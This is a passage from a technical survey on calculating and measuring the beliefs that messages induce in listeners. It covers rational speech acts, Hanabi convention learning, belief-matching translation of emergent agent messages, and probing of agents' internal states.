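The resulting belief covers only the states in the sample, so it can make a message seem more specific than it is. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely states and the speaker always sends a message in 100 of them and never in the others, the correct posterior for the real state is 0.01. Calculated over a sample of the real state and nine random alternatives, the posterior would be about 0.65 on average, because often none of the alternatives fits the message. Such figures are safer for comparing messages over the same sample, as Andreas and colleagues do in translation, than as absolute degrees of belief.

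### A listener who reasons about the speaker

So far the analyst has tried to find out how the speaker behaves. A listener meeting a speaker for the first time has to make assumptions about that behavior, and different assumptions lead to different beliefs even when listeners agree on what the words literally mean.

The rational speech act framework gives a precise way to calculate the belief a message should induce. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) considered a speaker who uses one word to pick out one of several objects. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely at the start, and the speaker says "blue". A literal listener rules out the green square and gives each blue object a probability of 1/2.

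A pragmatic listener also asks what else the speaker could have said. Frank and Goodman assume that speakers prefer specific words. If |w| is the number of objects that word w fits, the probability of choosing w for object r is

P(w | r) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

where the sum runs over the words that fit r. For the blue square, the options are "blue" and "square", which each fit two objects, so the speaker chooses "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, the options are "blue", which fits two objects, and "circle", which fits one. The speaker chooses "blue" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1), or 1/3. These probabilities go into the posterior formula as the speaker policy:

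| Object | Probability of "blue" | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

How strongly the listener favours the blue square depends on a parameter, α, which sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative words. In this example, replacing 1/|w| with 1/|w| to the power α gives the general rule. At α = 0 the speaker chooses evenly among the words that fit, and the listener's belief in the blue square returns to 0.5. The belief is 0.6 at α = 1 and about 0.71 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 as α grows. The word and the objects are the same in every case, so these differences come entirely from the listener's assumption about the speaker.

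Researchers have since used language models to supply the probabilities. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system for the reference game Wavelength. The system asks a model for several possible utterances, estimates in separate calls how likely the context is given each one, and samples its final choice from the results. This makes the method usable in ordinary language, where nobody can list every word and meaning, but any errors in the model's estimates carry over into the calculated beliefs.

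The rational speech acts framework requires messages to have literal meanings, so it doesn't directly apply to most emergent communication games, whose symbols have none. It fits better when the game's rules already fix what messages literally mean and agents invent conventions on top of those meanings.

### Learned conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is the main test of this kind. The deck has five colours, each with cards numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand.

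The rules guarantee that hints are literally true, so a card the partner calls red is red. The partner's choice of that hint over other actions can carry further information if the players share a convention, such as hinting a colour only when the card is safe to play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that conventions also make the absence of a signal informative. If a partner always warns about a certain danger, a player who receives no warning can infer that the danger is absent.

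Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the posterior calculation into the agents themselves. Their method maintains a public belief, which is a distribution over the players' hidden cards given only what everyone can see. Because it uses no private information, every player can calculate it and get the same answer. Each turn then goes as follows:

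1. A shared network selects a complete plan, which assigns an action to every set of cards the acting player might be looking at.
2. The acting player looks up the cards it actually sees and takes the assigned action.
3. Everyone rules out the sets of cards for which the plan assigned a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

All the players know the plan because they generate it from a random seed that they agreed on before the game, so P(m | s) is either 1 or 0. In the three-box coin game, if the plan is "A for left or right, B for middle", then after message A the belief in "left" is 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, and the belief in "right" is 0.29. If the plan changes on the next turn, the meaning of A changes too.

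The exact calculation is infeasible in Hanabi, where two players can start with about 62 trillion combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues instead keep a separate distribution for each card. To update it, they sample hands from the current belief and count those in which the plan would have produced the observed action. They used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Separate distributions can't represent how one card depends on another. For example, if a single red 5 must be in one of two positions, they can't show that it is in exactly one of them. Repeatedly correcting for the number of copies available recovers some of this information.

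The agents averaged 24.17 points over 100,000 games. People could spot some of their simpler conventions. When one agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner's next action was to play its own newest card more than 80 per cent of the time, even though the literal meaning of those hints has nothing to do with whether that card is playable. Foerster and colleagues also found that the public belief left about 40 per cent less uncertainty about the hidden cards than a belief based only on hints and card counts. An analyst who calculated beliefs from the literal hints alone would miss the information that accounts for this difference.

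These beliefs are correct only if the partner follows the policy used to calculate them. Foerster and colleagues trained the players together and gave each access to the other's policy. A player who meets a stranger may not know the stranger's policy, and a belief based on the wrong policy can be worse than no inference at all.

### Fixing the assumed speaker

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by choosing the assumed speaker in advance. Agents interpret every past action as if it came from a fixed policy, π₀, whatever policy actually produced it. They then learn the best policy, π₁, assuming that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

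The simplest π₀ acts at random. A random speaker is equally likely to send A in every state, so P(m | s) cancels from the posterior formula and the belief stays at the prior. In Hanabi, a hint from a random player still conveys its literal content, because the rules require hints to be true. For example, a listener told that a card is green learns its color but nothing about why the partner chose to mention it. Hu and colleagues call the resulting belief the grounded belief.

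Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess and earn half a point. Alice can signal with a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Agents that train together learn to use the light, but "on" comes to mean cat in some runs and dog in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the others scored −10.

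With off-belief learning, Bob's belief after seeing the light is still 0.5, so a guess scores 0 on average. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the pair reliably scores 5. This result depends on assuming random play only in the past. In cognitive hierarchies, an older approach, a first-level Alice expects Bob to act at random in the future too. She can't count on him to guess correctly even after he has seen the animal, so she ends the game for 1 point.

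One can then repeat the procedure with π₁ as the assumed speaker, and so on for each higher level. Hu and colleagues compare this to rational speech acts, which also start with a literal listener and add one step of reasoning at a time. In Hanabi, they obtain the beliefs by training a network on games in which everyone follows the assumed policy. The network learns to predict a player's own cards from the history of the game. It estimates the posterior directly, so it needs no separate model of P(m | s).

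The average two-player Hanabi scores show how the choice of assumed speaker affects performance. Other-Play, the comparison method, stops agents from basing conventions on arbitrary differences, such as those between colours.

| Agent | With itself | With an agent from a separate run | With a bot trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
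| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Ignoring conventions lowers level 1's score by about three points when it plays with itself, but its score drops almost no further when it plays with a separately trained partner. Most of the later improvement comes at level 2, where listeners assume that the speaker shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. Each level has a unique solution in theory, but in practice errors about rare situations accumulate, and the higher levels began to differ between runs in the cat-and-dog game.

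### Measuring what the literal belief leaves out

*The Convention Gap* (2026) uses the literal belief as a baseline for measuring conventions. It compares how often Hanabi plays would be expected to fail given only literal information with how often they actually fail. If the literal calculation gives a set of plays an average failure probability of 30 per cent and only 5 per cent of them fail, the gap is 25 percentage points.

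Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, apply this measure to people and to off-belief agents. They calculate the exact literal probabilities for the whole hand, not card by card. The gap was 1.57 points for level 1, which learns to read actions literally, 21.68 for level 5, and 26.16 for 425 human games from an online Hanabi platform.

The human advantage was largest when a hint pointed to one card and the player immediately played another. After colour hints of this type, human plays beat the literal prediction by about 61 points and level-5 plays by about 14. An analyst who knew only the literal meanings would think such a hint was about the wrong card. These plays are rare, though, and the figures don't describe casual players, because the platform's community teaches an explicit system of conventions.

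A positive gap also does not prove that a convention exists. Fukushima and Puphal note that a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards would produce a positive gap. A larger gap does not mean better play either, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people averaged 18.52.

Large language models bring their own assumptions about what a speaker would do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had several models play the cat-and-dog game. In one failed round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and reasoned that "on" would usually mean "cat", while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob and decided that the natural convention was "on" for "dog". Either reading makes sense for a listener who assumes the speaker follows that convention, but nothing in the game favours one over the other. Giving the models a shared written statement of coordination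 principles led them to choose the safe 5 points consistently. Like a fixed π₀, the statement gave both players the same starting point.

### What a listener should believe and what it does

Experiments with people show how far actual listeners can depart from the calculated belief.

Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant. They measured the prior by asking other people to bet after the speaker had used an unknown word. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at r = 0.99, which seemed to show that people reason about speakers as the model does. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, noticed that such reasoning could single out an object in only about 17 per cent of the original items. They repeated the study with 3,374 people and a wider range of scenes, and found that a literal listener,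 which used only word meanings and the prior, fitted the responses better than the model did.

The speakers' word choices in the new study gave listeners evidence about which object they meant. In scenes with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, people described the blue boot as "blue" 32 per cent of the time and the blue mitt as "blue" only 6 per cent of the time. With equal priors, the posterior formula gives a listener who hears "blue" a belief of 0.32 / 0.38, or 0.84, that the speaker means the blue boot. Sikos and colleagues conclude that listeners only rarely took the speakers' habits into account. But each person saw just one scene and had no chance to learn those habits, whereas trained agents get thousands of rounds of feedback.

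Artificial listeners can also diverge from the calculation. Hayler and colleagues prompted models 100 times in each role of the cat-and-dog game to estimate their policies. As Alice, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. An ideal listener who knew this would still assign each animal a probability of 0.5 after seeing the light, and would take the half point for declining to guess. As Bob, the same model guessed "cat" when the light was on, treating the light as informative even though its own policy as Alice made it uninformative.

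An agent trained on the game may come closer to the ideal, but the posterior formula would give 0.776 for "left" in the three-box game even if the listener's network ignored the message.

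## Translating messages by matching the beliefs they induce

Andreas and colleagues translate between agents' messages and English by pairing a learned message with the phrase that induces the most similar belief about the speaker's state. This method, belief-matching translation, is possible because we can calculate the belief a phrase should induce from how people use it, just as we can for an agent's message.

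Machine translation systems usually learn from parallel data, such as documents that exist in both languages. No such documents exist for a code that two networks have invented, and nobody speaks both languages. Belief matching instead needs records of agents playing a game with each other, records of how people describe the same situations, and a way to sample situations from the game.

### Why the most common phrase can mislead

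The conventional approach, which Andreas and colleagues call direct translation, picks the phrase m′ that people use most often in the states where the agent sends message m. That is the phrase with the highest value of

P(m′ | m) = Σ P(m′ | s) · P(s | m)

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible states. This works poorly when people and agents choose to talk about different things. In a talk about the method, Andreas and colleagues give the example of a hard question to which one speaker replies "not sure". Speakers of the other language sometimes reply "dunno", but often just guess "yes". Counting would then translate "not sure" as "yes".

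The same thing can happen in the two-box coin game. The agent sends A in 90 per cent of rounds where the coin is on the left and 30 per cent of those where it is on the right. Suppose people who play the game mostly say "ready", wherever the coin is. Occasionally they say "left" or "right", and sometimes they mix the two up.

| Phrase | Probability if coin is left | Probability if coin is right | Belief in "left" (lamp dark) | Probability of the phrase where the agent sends A |
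|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ready" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| "left" | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "right" | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Direct translation turns A into "ready", which gives the listener no information. "Left" matches A perfectly, because each is three times as likely when the coin is on the left as when it is on the right. People say "left" much less often than the agent sends A, but this does not affect the listener's belief.

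### The belief-matching score

Two messages might induce the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another, so the score has to average over contexts. For a message m and a candidate translation m′, it is

q(m, m′) = Σ P(s, c | m, m′) · D( P(· | m, c) ‖ P(· | m′, c) )

The first factor is a weight proportional to P(s, c) · P(m | s) · P(m′ | s), and the weights add up to 1. It is large for common situations in which the agent would probably send m and a person would probably say m′. The second factor is the KL divergence between the beliefs that the two messages induce in context c. A score of zero means that the two messages induce the same belief wherever both are used.

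Suppose the lamp is dark in half the rounds and shines over each box in a quarter of them. For "ready" as a translation of A, the divergence is 0.19 bits when the lamp is dark, 0.10 when it shines over the left box, and 0.21 when it shines over the right box. Weighting these contexts by 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19 gives a score of about 0.17 bits. The score for "right" is 0.85 bits and the score for "left" is zero, so the method translates A as "left".

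Because the belief induced by m comes first in the divergence, a phrase that rules out a state the message leaves open can receive an infinite score, while a phrase that is only vaguer than the message receives a finite one. The method therefore favours vague translations over falsely specific ones. The order of the two beliefs also means that translating an agent's message into English and back may not return the original message.

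*Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018), a dissertation, presents this as a theory of meaning that needs no logical formulas, because it maps an utterance directly to a distribution over states of the world. The talk describes the distribution over states in which speakers use an utterance as equivalent to the belief it induces in listeners. This equivalence holds for an ideal listener. The score matches ideal-listener beliefs on both sides of the translation and does not use the network that receives the message.

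### Calculating the score by sampling

Andreas and colleagues estimate the score with the sampled beliefs described earlier, which cover the speaker's real state and some alternatives. For each sampled pair of observations, they compute the KL divergence between the beliefs that the two messages induce. They then average the divergences, giving more weight to pairs in which the speaker's real state makes both messages likely. They repeat this for every phrase on a fixed list and choose the one with the lowest score.

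To translate from English, they run the same search over message vectors that agents sent during training.

The calculation requires P(m | s) for both kinds of speaker. An agent's message depends on its memory and its current observation, so Andreas and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to imitate the agent's messages from the observation alone. This simplifies the calculation, but the result is the belief of a listener who knows only an approximation of the speaker's policy. The network that predicts human phrases has the same design.

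One difficulty is that the messages are vectors of 64 numbers, so an agent may never send the same vector twice. During training, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every message, mainly because it helped the agents learn. The noise also spreads each message's probability over nearby vectors, so similar vectors induce similar beliefs.

The method chooses from a fixed list of phrases, so it cannot compose a new one. It also returns a phrase even when none on the list comes close to the message, so readers would need to see the scores to judge how well each translation matches.

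### How much reward a translation can cost

The score does not depend on what the listener does. The earlier example with shapes and levers, using "hexagon" and "many", showed that the translation that best matches beliefs can leave a listener unable to choose the right action. Andreas and colleagues therefore prove that good translations cannot reduce reward by much.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a rational listener, who forms beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the translation of a message has a score of at most D, a rational listener who hears the translation should earn on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original. D is measured in nats, which are units based on natural logarithms and equal about 1.44 bits each.

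The proof goes as follows:

1. For each context, let δ be the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the most they can disagree about the probability of any set of states. If one listener gives "left" a probability of 0.75 and another gives it 0.5, δ is 0.25.
2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2δ². The average of 2δ² over contexts is therefore at most D.
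3. The square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the average of δ is at most √(D/2).
4. Take any one action. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, its expected reward under one belief differs from its expected reward under the other by at most δ.
5. Let a be the best action after the original message and b the best action after the translation. Moving from the original belief to the translated one lowers the expected reward of a by at most δ. Under the translated belief, b does at least as well as a. Moving back to the original belief lowers the expected reward of b by at most δ again. Choosing b instead of a therefore costs at most 2δ.
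6. Averaged over contexts, the loss is at most 2 × √(D/2), which equals √(2D).

The guarantee is weak unless D is very small. When D is 0.02 nats, the bound allows a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the range of rewards. When D is 0.5 nats or more, the bound is uninformative because it allows a loss of 1 or more, and no listener can lose more than 1. Translating "hexagon" as "many" falls in this range, with a divergence of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

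Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Translating A as "ready" scores 0.17 bits, or about 0.115 nats, so the bound on the loss is 0.48. The translation changes the listener's chances of winning only when the lamp is dark, which happens in half the rounds with A. The listener then has to guess and wins 50 per cent of the time instead of 75, so its average loss is 0.125.

The proof also has a gap. Step 3 averages over contexts with the score's weights, which are small for contexts where people rarely use the phrase. But the listener earns its reward in every context where the agent sends the message, whether or not people would use the phrase there.

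An example with two equally common road layouts shows that this can matter. On both, the other car is in the junction half the time and sends a certain message exactly when it is there. On the first layout, people say "at the lights" exactly when they are in the junction. The second layout has no lights, and people there say it by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time when they are in the junction and 0.9 per cent of the time when they are outside it. The score for translating the car's message as "at the lights" is only 0.0023 nats, because the second layout has almost no weight, and the bound on the loss is 0.07. But on the second layout, a listener who hears "at the lights" is 90 per cent sure that the car is outside the junction. If the listener has to bet on where the car is, it loses every time on that layout, so its average loss over both layouts is 0.5.

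The proof does work if the score weights each context by how often the listener receives m there. This is close to how Andreas and colleagues describe the score in words, as a comparison over contexts where the first message is likely. In a real application, it would be worth checking whether people use the chosen phrase in all the same contexts as m.

The bound also applies only to rational listeners. Andreas and colleagues call this a weak requirement that a flexible network trained by gradient descent would probably meet. That is plausible for a network listening to its usual partner, but less certain for people, since participants in the experiment by Sikos and colleagues rarely took speakers' habits into account.

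### Finding a rare human strategy

Perhaps only a few people play a game the way the agents do. For example, 5 per cent of human drivers might announce when they enter the junction, while the rest report their compass direction. If the agents also announce the junction, direct translation will tend to produce compass directions, because those are what people usually say in the relevant states. Belief matching can still find the announcement, because each phrase of the rare strategy has a twentieth of the probability it would have in every state if everyone used that strategy, and this factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

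Proposition 2 in *Translating Neuralese* generalizes this, assuming that the human strategies have no phrases in common. The method chooses the phrase with the lowest score. So if one strategy has a phrase that scores zero for each of the agent's messages, and phrases from all the other strategies score above zero, the method translates every message into a phrase from the matching strategy.

Andreas and colleagues argue that strategies often do use separate phrases. Some drivers might give absolute positions and others relative ones, and some people might distinguish colours by lightness and others by hue. But different strategies can easily share words. Suppose the agent in the coin game always sends A for left and B for right. One group of people says "left" when the coin is on the left, while another says "left" to mean that the left box is empty. A translator who pools their records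 gets the following results with the lamp dark:

| Share of people in the first group | Belief in "left" after hearing "left" | Score of "left" for A | Score of "right" for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 bits | infinite |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |

When the two groups are the same size, the method has no basis for choosing a translation, even though half the people use exactly the agent's code. When the first group is only 20 per cent of people, the method translates A as "right", which works for most listeners but misleads those who use the agent's code.

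Andreas and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, under which strategies may share phrases as long as they use different ones in any given state. They say the method then recovers a mixture of strategies. The coin example meets this condition, since when the coin is on the left, one group says "left" and the other says "right". The condition therefore does not guarantee an exact translation.

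Frequency cutoffs can also exclude a very rare strategy before scoring begins. In the experiments, the list of driving phrases contained only messages that players had sent more than three times, and the list for bird pictures contained only the 50 most frequent two-word phrases.

### Colours, birds and driving

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. Two were reference games, in which both players saw a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker had to indicate which was the target. The human phrases came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. For colours, the list of phrases contained every individual word that occurred at least five times.

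For the driving game, the researchers recorded pairs of paid online workers who each steered a car through "thick fog" on an eight-by-eight grid. There were five road layouts. The workers could send messages of one to three words and had to send at least one per game. The researchers collected 382 games with more than 2,000 messages and kept 100 of the games for testing.

They compared belief matching with direct translation and with choosing a random message from the training data. Their main measure was a test in which the listener receives a translated message and two possible states, and must guess which state the speaker was in. Random guessing scores 0.5.

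When the message came from a person, the learned agent model made the guess. When it came from an agent, a simulated human made the guess, because testing every translation on real people would have been slow and hard to repeat. The simulated human was a simple regression model, fitted to human data, that scored how well a set of words matched a state. It made the same choices as real people 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent of the time for both birds and driving. Two independent random guessers would agree half the time, so the simulation is a usable substitute for real people, though it doesn't match them closely.

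The results from Andreas and colleagues are below. The last column gives the listener's score when the speaker uses the listener's language, without translation.

| Game and direction | Random | Direct | Belief matching | Own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
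| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching did best in every row. In the reference games, its advantage over direct translation was much larger from agent to human (14 and 18 points) than from human to agent (3 and 5 points). Scores were low in the driving game, where even speakers and listeners who shared a language often failed to identify the state, and direct translation did worse than chance.

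The simulated human understood the agents' translated colour messages slightly better than it understood human colour words. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data, and that translation preserved it. Another possible reason is that the agents had learned to tell two colours apart, whereas the human words came from a general collection of colour names.

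The translations were readable. One colour message was translated as "olive", "puke" and "pea". The best phrases for one bird message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". This suggests the agents distinguished birds by coarse features such as size and colour.

The state-guessing test comes closer to measuring belief than a task score does, but it records only which of two states the listener favours, not how sure the listener is. In the driving game, it also does not measure a trained listener's actual belief, because the guess presumably came from the model of how agents speak.

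A second test measured behaviour in the driving game. The researchers replayed a recorded human driver's moves and messages, so the human could not react to anything, and translated the messages for an agent driving the other car. Two agents with a common language earned an average reward of 1.93 and completed 71 per cent of games.

| Translation | Average reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
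| Random | 1.35 | 64% |
| Direct | 1.49 | 67% |
| Belief matching | 1.54 | 67% |

Belief matching recovered about a third of the difference in reward between random translation and a common language, while direct translation recovered about a quarter. With 100 test games and no margins of error, the 0.05 difference in reward between the two methods is weak evidence that belief matching helps agents cooperate. The evidence that it helps a listener identify the speaker's state is stronger, though the method optimises for this.

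### Translating without shared situations

Belief matching requires researchers to know how people would describe the situations in the game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) try to translate without this knowledge. They learn the translation from a collection of agents' messages and a separate collection of English image captions, without being told which caption goes with which message.

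They classify the method of Andreas and colleagues as using parallel data, although Andreas and colleagues say that they have none. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Andreas and colleagues have no list of messages paired with phrases but can connect the two through the states of the game. Their direct baseline does this by running the agent in states that already have a human label.

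Levy and colleagues' agents played reference games in which a listener had to pick the right photograph out of ten, based on a message of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The games differed in how the researchers chose the nine wrong photographs. For a picture of a giraffe, these could be random images, other giraffes, other animals, or images from a variety of categories. After training, the listeners picked correctly in 71 to 80 per cent of rounds, depending on the game.

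To build the translation system, the researchers took a language model trained on English and trained it further on the agents' messages, so that both languages shared one internal representation. They then trained it to translate text into the other language and back, and to repair text they had damaged. The method relies on two languages about similar subjects having similar patterns of use, which the system can align.

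Levy and colleagues scored each translation mainly by its similarity to human captions of the image the speaker had seen, counting the best match among five captions. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, the four games scored between 6.1 and 9.2, and the game with candidates from different categories scored highest. Translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07, so the translations of trained agents' messages contain information about the images. The same method scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, though from a smaller collection of text.

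Another test used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for the human captions. The translations usually captured the main object or theme, but missed finer details and sometimes added things not in the picture, such as a computer mouse.

None of these scores measures what a listener believes. A caption records what a person noticed in an image, while a message may convey something different to the listener. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents that had to distinguish one giraffe from another relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. A translation that reported the camera angle correctly would score poorly against a caption about a giraffe eating leaves, and a fluent caption could score well even if the message had conveyed only the background.

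Levy and colleagues suggest a better test for future work that, unlike belief matching, would use the actual listener. A system would translate a message into English and back into symbols, and the listening agent would judge how well the result captured the original. If the listener's probabilities for the candidate images changed, the translation would have lost something that mattered to that listener.

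### Recovering the speaker's rule

Another way to translate vectors is to train a network on examples with known answers. UniReps' blog project *Neural Babel* uses a game in which a speaker sees five objects and a subset of them that follows a rule, such as "red and circle". The speaker sends the listener a vector of 12 numbers. The listener sees one object at a time and uses the vector to predict whether it belongs to the subset. The pair reached 99.56 per cent accuracy.

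Vectors for different rules looked almost as similar as vectors for the same rule until UniReps subtracted the average vector from all of them. UniReps then trained a translator network on about 1.36 million vectors labelled with their rules. On new examples, the network produced exactly the right rule 38 per cent of the time. Different rules can pick out the same objects, so UniReps also measured how often the translated rule selected the correct subset, and found that it did so 43 per cent of the time. Only 61 per cent of the outputs were well-formed rules, but 71 per cent of those selected the correct subset, so much of the failure came from writing out a rule rather than from reading the vector.

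The first of these measures compares the translation with what the speaker had to describe. The second better reflects the listener's choices, because this listener almost always identifies the correct subset, so a rule that selects that subset usually agrees with the listener. But the second measure checks agreement in only one context. If the only red object in a set is also the only circle, "red" and "circle" select the same object, but they would lead to different beliefs in another set. The belief-matching score averages over contexts to detect such differences. UniReps did not compare the translated rules with the listener's own predictions, although the listener makes one for every object.

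All these systems translate messages for networks trained on a single game. Language-model agents that exchange internal vectors, like those in *Beyond tokens*, would be harder to translate by belief matching. The method requires sampling the states a speaker might be in and estimating how likely the speaker is to send a given vector in each. In a task such as writing software together, it isn't obvious which states to include. It would be easier to set up a state-guessing test, in which a reader sees the translated vector and two documents and guesses which document the speaking agent had read.

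## Decoding beliefs from the listener's internal state

Researchers can measure what a message changes in the actual listener, rather than an ideal one, by examining the listener's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. They usually do this with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some quantity from those numbers.

### Training a probe

Suppose the listener in the two-box coin game has a memory vector of 128 numbers. An analyst could probe its belief about the coin as follows:

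1. Run several thousand games. In each one, record the memory vector after the listener has seen the lamp and again after the message has arrived. Also record where the coin really is.
2. Set some of the games aside. With 128 numbers to work with, a probe can memorise accidents of the games it learns from, so only its predictions for the held-out games count.
3. Train one probe on the "before" vectors and another on the "after" vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of "left". Training adjusts the weights so that the coin's true position gets as high a probability as possible.
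4. For each held-out game, compare the two probabilities.

If the probes give "left" a probability of 0.5 before message A and 0.75 after it, the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is 0.19 bits. If the listener also receives a new observation when the message arrives, this figure reflects both. The analyst then needs a second set of games in which only the message differs.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, designed probes of this kind for agents that invent their own signals. Each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it observes only at the first of ten steps. Both agents must act on both states to earn the reward. Messages take one step to arrive. Wu and Xiao train linear probes to predict both states from an agent's memory at every step.

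In this design the two states are independent, so before the first message arrives, no probe should identify the partner's state in more than a third of held-out games, except by chance. If a later probe does better, the information must have come through the messages.

### When a probe's output counts as a probability

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy, meaning how often its most probable answer is right. Accuracy is not enough to measure a belief because it ignores how much probability the probe assigns to that answer. After A with the lamp dark, a probe that outputs 0.99 for "left" is right as often as one that outputs 0.75.

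The second probe is calibrated, because the coin is on the left in about 75 per cent of the games where it outputs 0.75. Log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true position, is 0.81 bits for this probe and 1.67 bits for the other. Poor calibration also distorts the measured effect of a message. If the "before" probe wrongly output 0.6 instead of 0.5, message A would seem to have changed the belief by only 0.07 bits.

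But a calibrated probe does not necessarily output the listener's own belief. The overconfident listener described earlier acts as if "left" had a probability of 0.99 after A. The coin is on the left in only 75 per cent of the games that leave its memory in this state, so a calibrated probe outputs 0.75. Training the probe to predict exact Bayesian beliefs instead of true positions would not help, because the target would also be 0.75. In both cases the probe measures how much information the memory contains, but the listener's confidence depends on how the rest of its network uses that information.

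### Comparing memory with exact Bayesian beliefs

There is a theoretical reason to expect something like a belief in a trained agent's memory. When an agent cannot see the whole state of its environment, its Bayesian belief about that state is a sufficient statistic, so it can store the belief, forget everything else it has observed, and still act optimally.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested this on recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from one step to the next. They trained networks with five types of memory cell to estimate future reward, and used two kinds of environment:

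- In the T-Maze, an agent sees a clue at the start of a long corridor and must remember it to turn the right way at the far end. In one version, the agent moves in a random direction on 30 per cent of its steps.
- In Mountain Hike, an agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In the "varying" version, it also starts without knowing which way it is facing.

For the mazes, Lambrechts and colleagues calculated the exact belief after each step. For the mountains they approximated it with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of possible positions and updates the set after each observation. They then estimated the mutual information between the memory vector and the belief, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Mutual information and reward both rose during training, and were correlated in every environment:

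| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the shorter maze without random moves, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information earned the maximum reward, and the best networks reached about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits. But an ideal agent in this maze is always certain of its position, so the result shows only that the networks remembered where they were and what the clue was. The mountains and the mazes with random moves are better tests of whether memory reflects uncertainty. Even there, high mutual information does not mean that the memory is organised as a set of probabilities, because the measure detects information in any form.

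Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks' memories came to hold less information about the beliefs an ideal observer would have about these variables, and more about the relevant ones. If listeners process messages in the same way, a listener that only has to pull a lever for "large" or "small" may discard the shape that the word "hexagon" conveyed. A probe for shape would then find little, even though the message was perfectly informative about it.

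*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) studies the same question in a model of how animals learn to predict rewards.

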